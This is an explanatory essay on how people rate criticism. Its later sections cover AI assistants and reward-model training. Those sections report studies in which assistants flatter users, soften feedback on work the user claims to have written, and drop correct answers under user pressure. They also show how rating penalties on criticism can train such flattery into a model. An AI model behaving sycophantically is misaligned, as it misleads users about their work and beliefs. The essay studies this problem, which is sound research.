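The peer review studies measure reactions to more than criticism, because a reviewer who recommends rejection also makes publication less likely. Rees, Burton and colleagues (2022), in *A method for the madness*, asked authors in health professions education why they had published a particular paper. On a scale of importance from 1 to 5, getting feedback from reviewers averaged 3.08, compared with 4.26 for communicating with others. Many authors therefore want criticism only moderately and put up with it mainly to get published. The NeurIPS authors rated their reviews before the final decisions, so they weren't reacting to an actual rejection, but they knew an unfavourable review made one more likely.

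Reviewers who recommend acceptance usually list some weaknesses too, so the 1.41-point gap compares two verdicts. It doesn't show what authors would have thought of a review with no criticism at all. An author might be delighted with a review that lists many faults if it recommends acceptance. The novelist's critic listed faults and also came close to giving a verdict when he told her that an agent would probably stop reading before page seven. On this evidence, that sentence may have lowered her opinion of him more than the rest of the letter did.

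A first-time novelist who asks for criticism has less to lose than an author at NeurIPS, because her critic can't stop anyone from publishing her book. She also asked for the criticism, which should make his motives look better. Both differences suggest she would be less biased against an unfavourable verdict. But people dislike even messengers who had no influence over the bad news they bring, so she would probably still rate an unfavourable critic somewhat lower. The medical students in the knot-tying study had no paper at stake, and those who were criticised were still less satisfied than those who were complimented. A first novel may also matter more to its author than one of several conference papers does to a researcher.

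The NeurIPS gap is a little under one star when converted to a five-star scale. If the novelist reacted as the average author there did, she would have given about three stars instead of two to an equally good critique that admired her chapter. That is a guess based on a different kind of critic and a different kind of work, and it doesn't explain why she wouldn't have given the admiring version four or five.

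The student studies apply less directly to requested criticism. A mark is not a critique that the student requested, and students rate months of lectures, homework and office hours, most of which isn't criticism. But in both cases it is probably difficult to know how much something has helped before trying to use it. Students at least rate a course after working through much of it, whereas the novelist rated her critique the same evening, before she had rewritten any of her pages.

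## Whether disliked criticism improves the work, and what makes it easier to accept

The novelist's two-star rating of the critique was probably too low if it led her to cut her six slow pages to one, but may have been too high if the critique discouraged her so much that she stopped working on the book. Judging which is more likely means looking at how feedback affects people's work, whether or not they like getting it.

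### Why feedback sometimes makes people worse

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on how well they were doing a task and people who didn't. Feedback raised performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, which put the average person who received it ahead of about 66% of those who didn't. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people who received feedback did worse.

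Some of those negative results must be due to chance. The comparisons averaged about 39 observations each, and in studies of that size, feedback that always helped by 0.41 standard deviations would appear to do harm roughly one time in ten. A third of the results were negative, which is far more than chance would explain, so feedback probably did lower performance in some settings.

Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that telling people they had failed affected their performance differently, on average, from telling them they had succeeded. In their explanation, people compare how they are doing with a goal and try to close the gap, but they can attend to only a few gaps at once, and feedback changes which ones they attend to. It can direct their attention to the details of the task, to how well they are doing it overall, or to themselves. Feedback helps less as attention moves from the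 task towards the self.

Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions*, argue that thinking about oneself uses up mental capacity that the task needs and sets off feelings that can get in the way. In their data, feedback containing praise and feedback containing destructive criticism both produced smaller gains than feedback without such cues. On this account, telling a novelist she's a born writer carries a similar risk to telling her she's no writer, because both draw her attention from her first page to her talent.

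Feedback also helped more on simple or familiar tasks, and writing a first novel is neither. Kluger and DeNisi remark that the people who probably need feedback most get the least from the usual kinds. Feedback helped more when people also had a goal, perhaps because they could compare the feedback with the goal instead of with themselves. The novelist might get more from a critique if she first sets a goal, such as letting the reader know by page two what the older sister wants.

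The theory has weaknesses. Kluger and DeNisi used the kind of feedback people received to infer where their attention went, and concluded that the effects also depended on poorly understood features of the task. Most of the feedback they examined, such as scores and grades, was unlike a critique of a chapter.

Kluger and DeNisi also criticise an influential 1956 review for treating the fact that people often like feedback as evidence that it improves their performance. Wanting to hear feedback is a different motive from wanting to do better. The inference that disliked feedback doesn't work is just as weak.

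### Whether criticism makes people want to stop

A critique could improve one chapter and still make a novelist less keen to write another. *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fong, Patall and colleagues, 2018) pooled 78 studies of intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. The researchers in these studies criticized people regardless of how well they had done. Because people could learn little from this criticism, the studies come close to isolating the effect of being told that they had done badly.

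The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, from the analyses that allow the true effect to vary between studies.

| Criticism compared with | Intrinsic motivation | Belief in one's own competence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral comments or no feedback | −0.06 (45 samples, not significant) | −0.51 (8 samples, not significant) |
| Praise | −0.36 (100 samples) | −1.00 (36 samples) |

Criticised people were less motivated than praised people, but on average no less motivated than people who got no feedback. Much of that gap may therefore come from praise raising motivation. Praised and criticised people differed much more in how competent they felt, so a writer could feel far less able after a critique and still want to write.

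The effects vary widely around these averages. Fong and colleagues estimate that the effect of criticism compared with no evaluation could plausibly fall anywhere between −1.32 and 1.20 in a new study. In the three studies that measured motivation both before and after, motivation fell by 0.44 after criticism and didn't change significantly without it. Criticism tended to increase motivation in published studies (0.23) and reduce it in unpublished ones (−0.24), so reading only the published studies would give too positive a picture.

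Criticism did less harm when it came with instructions on how to improve, and when it measured people against a fixed standard ("eight of your ten answers were wrong") instead of against their classmates. Compared with no evaluation, face-to-face criticism had almost no effect on motivation (0.01), whereas written or recorded criticism reduced it (−0.49). Only eight samples received written or recorded criticism, and the studies differed in other ways too. Still, the difference suggests that the novelist's critic might have done better to talk to her than to write.

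Hardly any of this evidence resembles asking a friend or an editor for criticism. The evaluators were experimenters, so Fong and colleagues couldn't examine whether a close or expert critic has a different effect. Accurate criticism, unlike made-up criticism, also gives people a chance to fix the fault and feel competent again.

### Whether criticism changes what people do

In 2005 James Smither, Manuel London and Richard Reilly pooled 24 studies that tracked people's ratings after they received 360-degree feedback. The ratings generally improved, but only slightly. Smither, London and Reilly proposed that people are more likely to improve if they see a need to change, react well to the feedback, believe they can change, and set goals.

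Even a slight improvement in ratings may overstate the effect of the feedback. Someone whose colleagues rated her unusually low one year will tend to score higher the next, because part of the low score was bad luck. Colleagues who know that a manager has seen her scores may also rate her more kindly, even if she behaves no differently.

What people do with the feedback seems to matter. In 1999 Walker and Smither published a five-year study of managers rated by their subordinates. Managers who met their subordinates to discuss the previous year's ratings improved more than those who didn't. The same managers also improved more in years when they had held such meetings than in years when they hadn't, so the effect isn't explained by better managers being the ones who held meetings. But they may have held them in years when they were already trying harder.

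In the public-speaking contest described earlier, Abi-Esber and colleagues found that speakers whose partners gave them less constructive feedback improved less in their second speech. They write that giving less feedback "resulted in" less improvement, but the design doesn't support that causal claim because the partners chose how much feedback to give. A weak first speech could also explain the result, since it gives a partner more to comment on and the speaker more room to improve. Attentive partners may also have helped in other ways, such as by taking the rehearsal seriously.

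Boehler and colleagues avoided this problem in their knot-tying experiment by assigning criticism at random. The criticised students learned more but were slightly less satisfied. However, the criticism concerned technique, where Kluger and DeNisi would expect feedback to work best, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the effects of telling a writer to cut the whole opening.

### Saying why the criticism is so demanding

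Critics can change how they deliver criticism without changing which faults they report. If the recipient reacts differently, the difference comes from the delivery.

*The Mentor's Dilemma* (1999), by Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross, reports the best-known experiments of this kind. Black and White university students wrote a letter commending a favourite teacher, believing a journal might publish it, and then received a critical review. The researchers expected Black students to have more reason to wonder whether a White reviewer was biased against them. After plain criticism, Black students rated the reviewer as more biased than White students did and were less motivated to work on the letter.

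Other students received the same criticism but were also told that the reviewer was applying high standards and believed they could meet them. In this group, Black students responded as favourably as White students. General praise for the letter worked less well, as did mentioning the high standards without the reassurance. Cohen, Steele and Ross changed how students rated the critic and how motivated they felt, but did not show that students revised more.

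David Yeager and colleagues tested revision directly in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014), with 12- and 13-year-olds who had written an essay for class. Teachers marked the essays as usual, and the researchers attached one of two notes to each essay without the teacher knowing which. One note said the teacher had high expectations and knew the pupil could meet them. The other said only that the comments were there to provide feedback. Pupils could then revise their essays if they wanted to.

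The share of Black pupils who revised rose from about one in six to about seven in ten, with a smaller rise among White pupils. In a second experiment, the note improved the quality of the final drafts. The effects were strongest among Black pupils who trusted their school least.

These are large effects for one sentence on a note, and the first classroom experiment involved only a few dozen pupils. Cohen co-wrote both papers, so the second is a useful test in a new setting but not an independent replication. A large experiment by a different team, with revision as the main outcome, would be stronger evidence than either paper.

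The effect may also depend on mistrust. The pupils may have feared that they were criticized because the teacher thought little of them, and the note gave them a better explanation. The novelist chose her critic, so she may already believe that he means well, and the sentence would then help her less. The sentence also has to be true. If an editor tells every client that she can reach a publishable standard, the clients learn nothing about their own ability, and they may discover this when they talk to one another.

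### Friendlier wording

In *Fruitful Feedback* (2017), Thi Thao Duyen Nguyen and colleagues had people write something online, receive a critique and then revise. The researchers varied whether the critique included warm, encouraging language and whether the writer knew who the critic was. Warm language and an anonymous critic both improved how people received the critique and the work they produced afterwards.

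The benefit of anonymity is perhaps surprising, since recipients care about a critic's credibility, which is hard to judge in somebody unknown. But a writer also loses less face when her critic is a stranger she will never meet. In *FeedQUAC* (Long, Wannamaker and colleagues, 2025), eight designers tried an AI system that commented on their work as they drew, and said they felt less pressure than when a person gave them feedback. The study is only suggestive, because it was so small and didn't compare different wordings. It reports how the designers felt and doesn't show that their designs got better.

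Writing tutors routinely combine warmth with criticism. Of the ten university tutors interviewed for *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), six said they ask students "How do you feel?" and five said they use encouragement and compliments to build confidence. Tutors also learn to describe their own reactions as readers, and to explain the reasons behind a comment so that the student can use the reasoning next time.

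This practice fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory, because a comment like "I lost track of who was speaking" keeps the writer's attention on the page. Liu and colleagues built an AI writing assistant on these principles and asked 30 instructors, tutors and researchers to assess it. Their approval is evidence that the design matches how tutors like to work, but it doesn't show that students revise better.

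### Where to put the praise

Managers and teachers often learn to sandwich criticism between two compliments. In *Feedback Sandwiches Affect Perceptions but Not Performance* (2013), Jay Parkes and colleagues reported two studies of medical students who received written feedback from fellow students on their notes about patients. Students thought the sandwiches improved their later notes, but the researchers found no evidence that they did.

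When criticism comes between compliments, the recipient may remember the compliments and miss the criticism, or may learn to treat the opening compliment as a warning. Critics who add praise because the format calls for it also tend to make it general, and "you write beautifully" doesn't help a novelist revise.

Specific praise is useful because it tells a writer what to leave alone. If the quarrel on page seven is the best scene in the chapter, she needs to know that before she starts cutting. A critique that omits such praise is less useful as well as less pleasant, so it would deserve a lower rating even from a reader with no feelings about the book.

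Medical students also differ from many other writers because they have to write the next clinical note however they feel about the last one, whereas a first-time novelist can stop. Praise that doesn't improve the novelist's next draft might still be the reason they write it.

### Preparing the recipient

One of the most-studied ways to make criticism easier to accept is a self-affirmation exercise, which the recipient does beforehand. People spend a few minutes writing about a value that matters to them, such as family or religion, and that is unrelated to the criticism. The theory, which Steele proposed in the 1980s, is that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, so a woman who has just thought about being a devoted mother has less need to defend herself as a novelist.

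In Catalina Toma and Jeffrey Hancock's *Self-Affirmation Underlies Facebook Use* (2013), people gave a speech and received negative feedback on it. Those who had first looked at their own Facebook profile were more willing to accept the feedback as fair than those who had looked at a stranger's. Nobody gave the speech again, so the study doesn't show whether accepting the feedback improved it.

Most of the evidence on behaviour comes from studies of health messages, such as warnings to smokers. A 2015 meta-analysis by Tracy Epton and colleagues found that self-affirmation increased people's acceptance of these messages by 0.17 standard deviations and changes in their behaviour by 0.32 standard deviations. Like criticism, a health warning tells people something unwelcome, but it is about how they live, not something they made and are proud of. Results in schools have been less consistent.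 Paul Hanselman and colleagues tried self-affirmation exercises with two successive year groups in one American school district. They saw a benefit for minority pupils' grades in the first group, but it didn't reliably reappear in the second.

The timing of self-affirmation seems to matter. Clayton Critcher, David Dunning and David Armor found in 2010 that it reduced defensiveness when people did it before receiving threatening feedback. After the feedback, it worked only if they hadn't yet reached a defensive conclusion. For the novelist, this would mean spending ten minutes on the exercise before she opens the critique, because it probably won't help once she has decided that her critic is a snob.

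### One critique in two versions

Suppose the novelist's critic drafts his letter twice. Both drafts make the same claims about the chapter.

| Part of the letter | Blunt version | Warmer version |
|---|---|---|
| First line | "You asked for brutal." | "I've judged this as I would a published novel, because I think you can get it there." |
| The opening | "Six pages of town. Nobody wants anything." | "I read six pages about the town before any character wanted something." |
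| The sisters | "The sisters are the same person talking to herself." | "The sisters speak in the same voice, so I kept losing track of who was talking." |
| The agent | "An agent would probably bin this before page seven." | "An agent would probably stop reading before page seven." |

The warmer version is just as frank about the faults. It would have been softer if the critic had written that the opening "could perhaps move a little faster", which describes a smaller problem that is easier to fix. A writer who read that might trim two paragraphs and send the chapter out. She might also give the letter five stars, although it had misled her.

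The first line of the warmer version adds the critic's opinion of what she can achieve. If he doesn't hold that opinion, he should leave the line out and keep the rest.

The evidence above suggests that the warmer letter would hurt less and that the novelist would think better of the critic. She may find the two letters about equally accurate, since she can check both against the same six pages. It is harder to predict whether she would revise more after the warmer letter. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment and the classroom notes suggest that she would, but the evidence on feedback sandwiches suggests that people can like a format more without doing better work.

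An experiment with writers could show whether a low rating means that criticism was less useful or only that it felt worse. Suppose 100 writers receive blunt critiques and rate them 2.3 stars on average, while another 100 receive warmer versions with the same content and rate them 3.4 (these are invented figures). If 50 writers in each group revise their openings, and independent editors judge the revisions equally good, the 1.1-star difference reflects how the critiques felt, not how useful they were. If 55 writers revise after the warmer critique and only 35 after the blunt one, the lower rating was a sign that the blunt wording would keep some writers from improving their chapters. Wording that stops people from using accurate criticism is a fault in the critique.

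Some writers will prefer the blunt letter. Someone who asks for brutality may distrust anything that sounds like a teacher, or may find the joke about the sisters easier to remember. A critic can't tell from the averages in these experiments what a particular writer prefers, so he would do well to ask.

### What two stars can tell a critic

A novelist's two-star rating of a critique is most informative when she can point to an error in the critique. If the critic says that no character in her chapter wants anything, and she replies that the older sister announces on page two that she is selling the house, anyone with the chapter can confirm that the critic missed this.

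A low rating can also be a fair response to vagueness. "The pacing is off" may describe the chapter correctly, but it's hard to act on because she has to work out where and why. Fong and colleagues' results suggest that criticism without instructions is also more likely to put her off. The critic can find out whether vagueness was the problem by asking what she plans to change. If she doesn't know, he should suggest specific changes before he defends his letter.

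A writer's dislike of criticism aimed at her personally, such as "you have no ear for dialogue", is the hardest to interpret, because such criticism hurts and is usually worse criticism too. It goes well beyond the evidence of one chapter, and it draws her attention to herself, where Kluger and DeNisi found feedback least helpful. If she rates it poorly because it hurt, she is still right that it is flawed.

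The critique in the original example was accurate and specific, and it discussed only the chapter. It could have said more about what to do next and which scenes to keep, and a fair reader might take off a star for that. If the writer goes on to cut the opening and make the sisters' voices distinct, the rest of what she took off her rating probably reflects the sting of the criticism. In that case the critic has no reason to leave those faults out of his next letter, though he could still change his first line. If she stops writing instead, her rating was the first sign of a problem that mattered more than the chapter, and he would be wrong to dismiss it as hurt feelings.

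## How users rate AI assistants that criticise them

If the novelist had sent her chapter to an AI assistant, her two-star rating would have gone to its developer, who can't ask her what she meant by it. Developers train assistants on such ratings, so it matters whether users generally give an assistant lower ratings for criticising them.

In several experiments so far, people rated an assistant that challenged them lower than one that agreed with them. But users don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already provide. The people who gave these ratings also hadn't asked for criticism.

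### An assistant told to put accuracy first

Naveed and Fain made four versions of one assistant by giving GPT-5.4-mini different hidden instructions. The accuracy-first version had to correct mistakes directly and keep its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. The gently supportive version had to affirm the user's view before raising any concern, and the eager-to-please version had to agree even when it had doubts. The default version received no extra instructions.

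Before recruiting any users, they tested how the four versions behaved:

| Test | Accuracy first | Default | Gently supportive | Eager to please |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to general knowledge questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct answers after a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong one | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| More positive feedback if the user claimed to have written the work | 64.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
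| More positive feedback if the user claimed to like the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |

The four versions had about the same level of knowledge, but they differed greatly in how easily a user could persuade them to abandon a correct answer. For the last two rows, the assistant commented on arguments, mathematical work and poems, and an AI judge compared its comments with and without the user's claim. With ties excluded, 50% would mean the claim made no difference. The default assistant was usually kinder about a poem if the user said she had written it, and even the accuracy-first version had some of this tendency.

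In the opinion study, 200 American adults each discussed three debatable statements, such as that a four-day working week should become standard, with one version of the assistant. After each discussion they rated the assistant from 1 to 5 on trust, satisfaction and respect for their viewpoint. The accuracy-first assistant averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the eager-to-please one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the default. After adjusting for the topic and for participants' initial views, Naveed and Fain found that the accuracy-first assistant scored lower than all three other versions, by 0.7 to 0.8 points on respect and 0.5 to 0.6 on satisfaction.

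These results don't show that people prefer falsehoods. One of the topics, whether governments should ban single-use plastics, has no agreed right answer, and the accuracy figures in the table come from questions that the participants never saw. The accuracy-first instructions also required the assistant to skip unnecessary praise, keep its replies short and point out flawed reasoning even when nobody had asked. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether users disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it.

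The question about respect is also hard to interpret, because people may feel that their viewpoint got less respect when an assistant objects to it, however politely. Satisfaction and trust ratings are better evidence, and the accuracy-first assistant still scored well above the middle of the scale on both.

Users became less sure of their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6% of those with the default, although the overall difference between the four versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .056). Losing some confidence about a contested question may mean that a person has learned something. It could also be unpleasant enough to lower their satisfaction, but Naveed and Fain did not test this.

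Their writing study is closer to the novelist's situation because its 198 participants received feedback on their own work. Participants had to get at least two rounds of feedback on each of their two emails, but they didn't rate the assistant afterwards, so the study can't show whether people mark down an assistant that criticises their writing.

The email study can show whether the kind of assistant that users in the opinion study liked least was also less useful. On a scale from 0 to 5, emails improved by an average of 0.34 points after accuracy-first feedback, 0.29 after default feedback, 0.32 after gently supportive feedback and 0.24 after eager-to-please feedback. Final quality did not differ significantly, but accuracy-first feedback could still have a modest advantage. The results are compatible with it beating the default by up to 0.18 points, more than half the average improvement.

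### Quarrels and personal problems

Users also rate assistants higher for agreeing with them on more personal questions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments about conflicts between people. In one, 804 participants imagined being in a dispute from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either that person or the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant over eight rounds.

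Participants rated the quality of the supportive replies 9% higher in both experiments. They also trusted the supportive assistant more and were more willing to use it again. In the live conversations, it left people 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The 9% figures come from a preprint and may differ from those in the longer version that Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

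The gap in favour of the supportive reply was 9% in both experiments, even though people who only imagined a dispute had little reason to feel hurt by a reply that took the other side. They may have succeeded in imagining the dispute as their own, or they may have thought that a supportive reply was a better way to answer someone in distress. In the peer review study at NeurIPS, only the authors clearly preferred favourable reviews, so outcome bias was the likely explanation. Here, outcome bias is harder to separate from a general taste for kindness.

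In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let people choose between assistants. Five hundred adults described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed their views, one stayed impartial, and one questioned their views and offered counterarguments. All three had the same instructions about tone and style, so manner is a less likely explanation than in Naveed and Fain's study.

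When participants chose the assistant they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The test statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues report implies that 125 and 102 people chose the other two, though it can't be used to tell which number belongs to which assistant. So at least a fifth of the participants preferred the assistant that challenged them.

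People who chose the affirming assistant were more likely than the others to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say it was easy to talk to. But people in all three groups were about equally likely to say their choice gave the most useful advice, so perceived usefulness doesn't explain why the affirming assistant was the most popular choice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective.

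A three-week experiment by the same researchers complicates the finding about usefulness. They randomly assigned people to one of the three assistants or to none. They chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who talked to the affirming assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than those who talked to the other two. Users may therefore sincerely describe flattering advice as helpful, at least when they have nothing to compare it with.

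### More flattery than the default

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that the most flattering assistant was not the most popular. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how many tedious counting jobs to take on. Participants said which way they were leaning, and for most decisions they then talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding.

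Participants discussed some decisions with a default chatbot and others with one that had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Even the default chatbot was not neutral, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. With the extra instruction, the share rose to 77%.

Participants rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they wanted to use the same chatbot again 65% of the time, and the extra flattery lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, a marginally significant drop. The researchers carried out this choice for a random 1% of participants, so it had some consequence. These effects are statistically fairly clear but tiny. Participants also rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o, more than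 twice the difference that extra flattery made to usefulness ratings.

Naveed and Fain similarly found that neither of their sycophantic assistants scored significantly higher than the default. Both studies fit the idea that ratings rise with agreeableness up to roughly the level of current chatbots and then level off or fall slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to give the amount of validation users like best. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't include a chatbot more critical than the default.

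The type of task may also matter. Many of the decisions affected participants' pay, and some had a correct answer, so a chatbot that only encouraged people could cost them money. The default chatbot reduced errors on questions with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. It also moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, while the more flattering chatbot had no significant effect of this kind.

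Participants in this experiment were deciding how many counting jobs to accept, and none of them was told that something they had made was bad. A novelist has more reason than they did to enjoy flattery, and she may take months to discover that it was misleading.

### What people say they want and what they reward

In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, cited by Naveed and Fain, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied how well such stated preferences match the ratings people give.

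The analysis covered 1,396 participants in 35 countries from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that an AI model's responses were factual, helpful, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints, and consistent with the participant's own values. They then held up to seven conversations. Up to four models answered the first message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Because these answers were to the same message, comparing their ratings shows which features the participant rewarded.

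The researchers measured features of each answer and tested whether people gave more weight to the features that matched their stated priorities:

weight on a feature = average weight + γ × stated importance of the matching quality

For example, they measured how factual an answer was by the number of figures and capitalised names per hundred words. γ would be positive if answers full of figures and names gained more rating points from people who said that factual answers mattered most than from other people. Across the seven qualities, γ averaged 0.09 rating points with a standard error of 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

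These measures were too crude to show that people don't know what they want. An answer with many names and figures can still be wrong, and participants hardly saw such answers as more factual. Chen, Zheng and Zhu then measured each answer by how other participants had perceived the model that produced it. With this measure, γ averaged 0.93 points. People who said that creativity mattered tended to give higher ratings to models that other people found creative. When the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, the average fell to −0.06.

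Users' stated priorities predict their ratings, but only by about a point on a 100-point scale. Answer length had the largest effect, though the survey hadn't asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer than their rivals scored 5.56 points higher, while a similar increase in refusals or disclaimers about being an AI lowered scores by 2.14 points.

People's priorities among the seven qualities did little to predict how much they rewarded length, but participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded it less in later ones. This estimate is rough because the researchers found the requests with simple text rules, which missed most of the indirect ones.

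Chen, Zheng and Zhu also tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time. Adding people's stated priorities didn't detectably improve its accuracy, and adding their specific requests improved it by only 0.13 percentage points. A better model that also treated everyone alike improved accuracy by 1.11 points. People's stated priorities could still be genuine, even though they were of little use for predicting individual ratings.

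The seven qualities that participants rated didn't include candour or willingness to criticise, so the data can't show whether people who say they want criticism go on to reward it. The quality closest to agreeing with the participant was the one about the participant's own values. Participants initially rated it the least important of the seven, with an average of 54. When they later rated their reasons for choosing an answer, it averaged 67, and it was the only quality that scored higher as a reason than as a priority.

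Agreement may therefore matter more to people when they choose an answer than when they describe what they want in general. This is weak evidence, though, because participants could skip the question when values seemed irrelevant, which would raise the average. The dataset's creators had also steered about 61% of the conversations towards values or controversial topics, where agreement is likely to matter most.

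Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar mismatch between separate groups. In a survey of 228 people, participants said emotional support and validation were more important from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet people who chose the affirming assistant in the later experiment gave feeling understood as one of their main reasons.

### When the user asks for harsh criticism

A brief search turned up no experiment in which users asked an assistant for harsh or brutally honest criticism, received it and then rated it, though one may exist. In the best-known studies of sycophancy, participants receive criticism they didn't ask for, because researchers usually set the assistant's behaviour through instructions that participants can't see. They hide the instructions so that people rate the conversation and not a label describing the assistant.

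In a study that came close to testing requested criticism, Ibrahim and colleagues made an assistant challenging by inserting a hidden exchange in which a user told it to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. The model therefore responded as though someone had asked for criticism, but the person reading its replies had not.

Some design tools let an assistant openly play a harsh critic. Long and colleagues gave FeedQUAC, their commentary tool for designers, several personas, including an empathetic mentor, a cheerleader, and a "grumpy old design critic" who points out flaws and doesn't have to add praise. A designer who picked the grumpy critic would be requesting blunt criticism, much as the novelist did. But their study didn't compare how designers rated the personas.

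Asking for criticism could narrow the rating gap. Employees in the study by Landis, Fisher and Menges thought better of people whose advice they had requested, and users who typed "be brutal" have little reason to object to bluntness. But criticism would still disappoint users who asked because they wanted praise they could believe. The current experiments can't show which effect is larger.

Existing ratings of chatbots wouldn't settle this either, because users who ask for honest criticism may not get it. The default assistant in Naveed and Fain's tests tended to soften its feedback when users said that the work was theirs. If it also does this when they ask for brutality, a high rating for a "brutally honest" critique may be for something much gentler.

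### Criticism from a machine and from a person

Criticism might be easier to accept from an AI assistant. It can't be jealous of the novelist or tell her friends that her book is dull, and she has less reason to suspect it of showing off. But she may doubt that it can judge fiction.

In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers rated feedback written by a language model, an expert or a peer, and guessed which of the three had written it. The table compares the average ratings grouped by actual author with those grouped by guessed author.

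| Feedback | Usefulness | Acceptance | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 7.52 | 8.25 | 1.93 |
| Believed to be by a language model | 5.87 | 6.90 | 2.73 |
| Written by an expert | 7.24 | 7.95 | 2.63 |
| Believed to be by an expert | 7.91 | 8.48 | 2.32 |
| Written by a peer | 5.98 | 6.96 | 2.47 |
| Believed to be by a peer | 7.00 | 7.78 | 2.10 |

On average, the trainees gave their highest ratings to feedback the language model had written and their lowest to feedback they thought it had written. Prejudice against machines may explain some of this, but trainees may also have guessed that a machine wrote some of the feedback because they already thought poorly of it. The results are for feedback in general and may not apply to criticism in particular.

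A tutoring study suggests that the source of criticism matters less. The computer science students in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) worked with tutors they perceived as human or AI. Fourteen of them commented on tutors' mistakes, responses to questions or strictness about wording. Some found the strictness "nitpicky". Two complained about the AI tutor's strictness, one about the human tutor's, and two about both.

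Students reported five mistakes by each kind of tutor, and the researchers saw no consistent difference in how students reacted. Students thought less of a tutor after a mistake, but they usually played the mistake down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. The study had so few students that it could have detected only a very large difference.

A machine's apparent competence seems to matter too. Participants in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) received favourable or unfavourable decisions from an AI manager. They reacted more mildly to unfavourable decisions when the researchers had described the manager as highly competent than when they had described it as less competent. This resembles the finding that bank employees were more likely to accept feedback from sources they thought credible. The AI manager study had no human manager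 for comparison, so it can't show whether people hold machines to a different standard.

Some complaints about machine critics are about the quality of their criticism. One peer reviewer in Chen, Zhong and colleagues' survey said that a tool that tells him to be more detailed should also tell him how. If people dismiss criticism because it is vague, getting the same comments from a person shouldn't help much.

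Machines can produce more criticism than people can. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), trainee counsellors received AI feedback on their practice replies. Those who received criticism of most of their replies felt overwhelmed. "It feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI," said one. Another was upset that the feedback kept repeating the same point.

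A human supervisor might raise one point and save the rest for the next session, partly to spare the trainee and partly to save time. An AI assistant has no such limit unless someone sets one. It could give a novelist forty accurate comments on her first chapter within a minute. If she then gave it two stars, she might be objecting to the number of comments rather than their content.

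## What an assistant learns when it is trained on these ratings

The developer of an AI assistant may use the novelist's two-star rating, along with many others, to train the system that answers the next novelist.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages of ChatGPT's training. The company starts with a model that can already predict text and fine-tunes it on good replies written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write replies that score highly on several reward signals. Human ratings usually enter at this last stage, through the reward model.

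### From ratings to scores

Paid raters or users often compare two replies to the same prompt and choose one. To turn these choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply wins 73% of comparisons if it is one point ahead and 88% if it is two points ahead. Developers adjust the reward model until its predicted win rates match people's choices as closely as possible.

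Suppose an assistant could send the novelist either an accurate critique or a vague, approving reply that calls her chapter atmospheric and says it may need a little tightening. In this invented example, the critique is worth 5.5 and the vague reply 4.5. If people chose on merit alone, the vague reply would win 27% of comparisons.

Suppose that people also take 1.4 points off a reply for being critical, which was the gap among the NeurIPS authors. The critique's rating drops to 4.1, and people choose the vague reply in 60% of comparisons. A reward model trained on these choices will score the vague reply about 0.4 points higher than the critique. Its training data contain only the choices, so it can't separate the critique's quality from the penalty for being critical.

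The 1.4-point penalty comes from a seven-point rating scale, and a point there may not equal a point in the Bradley-Terry formula. If each point counted for half as much, the vague reply would win 38% of comparisons without the penalty and 55% with it. The penalty changes the winner at either scale because it is larger than the critique's one-point advantage. A critique two points better than its rival would still win most comparisons.

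### From scores to behaviour

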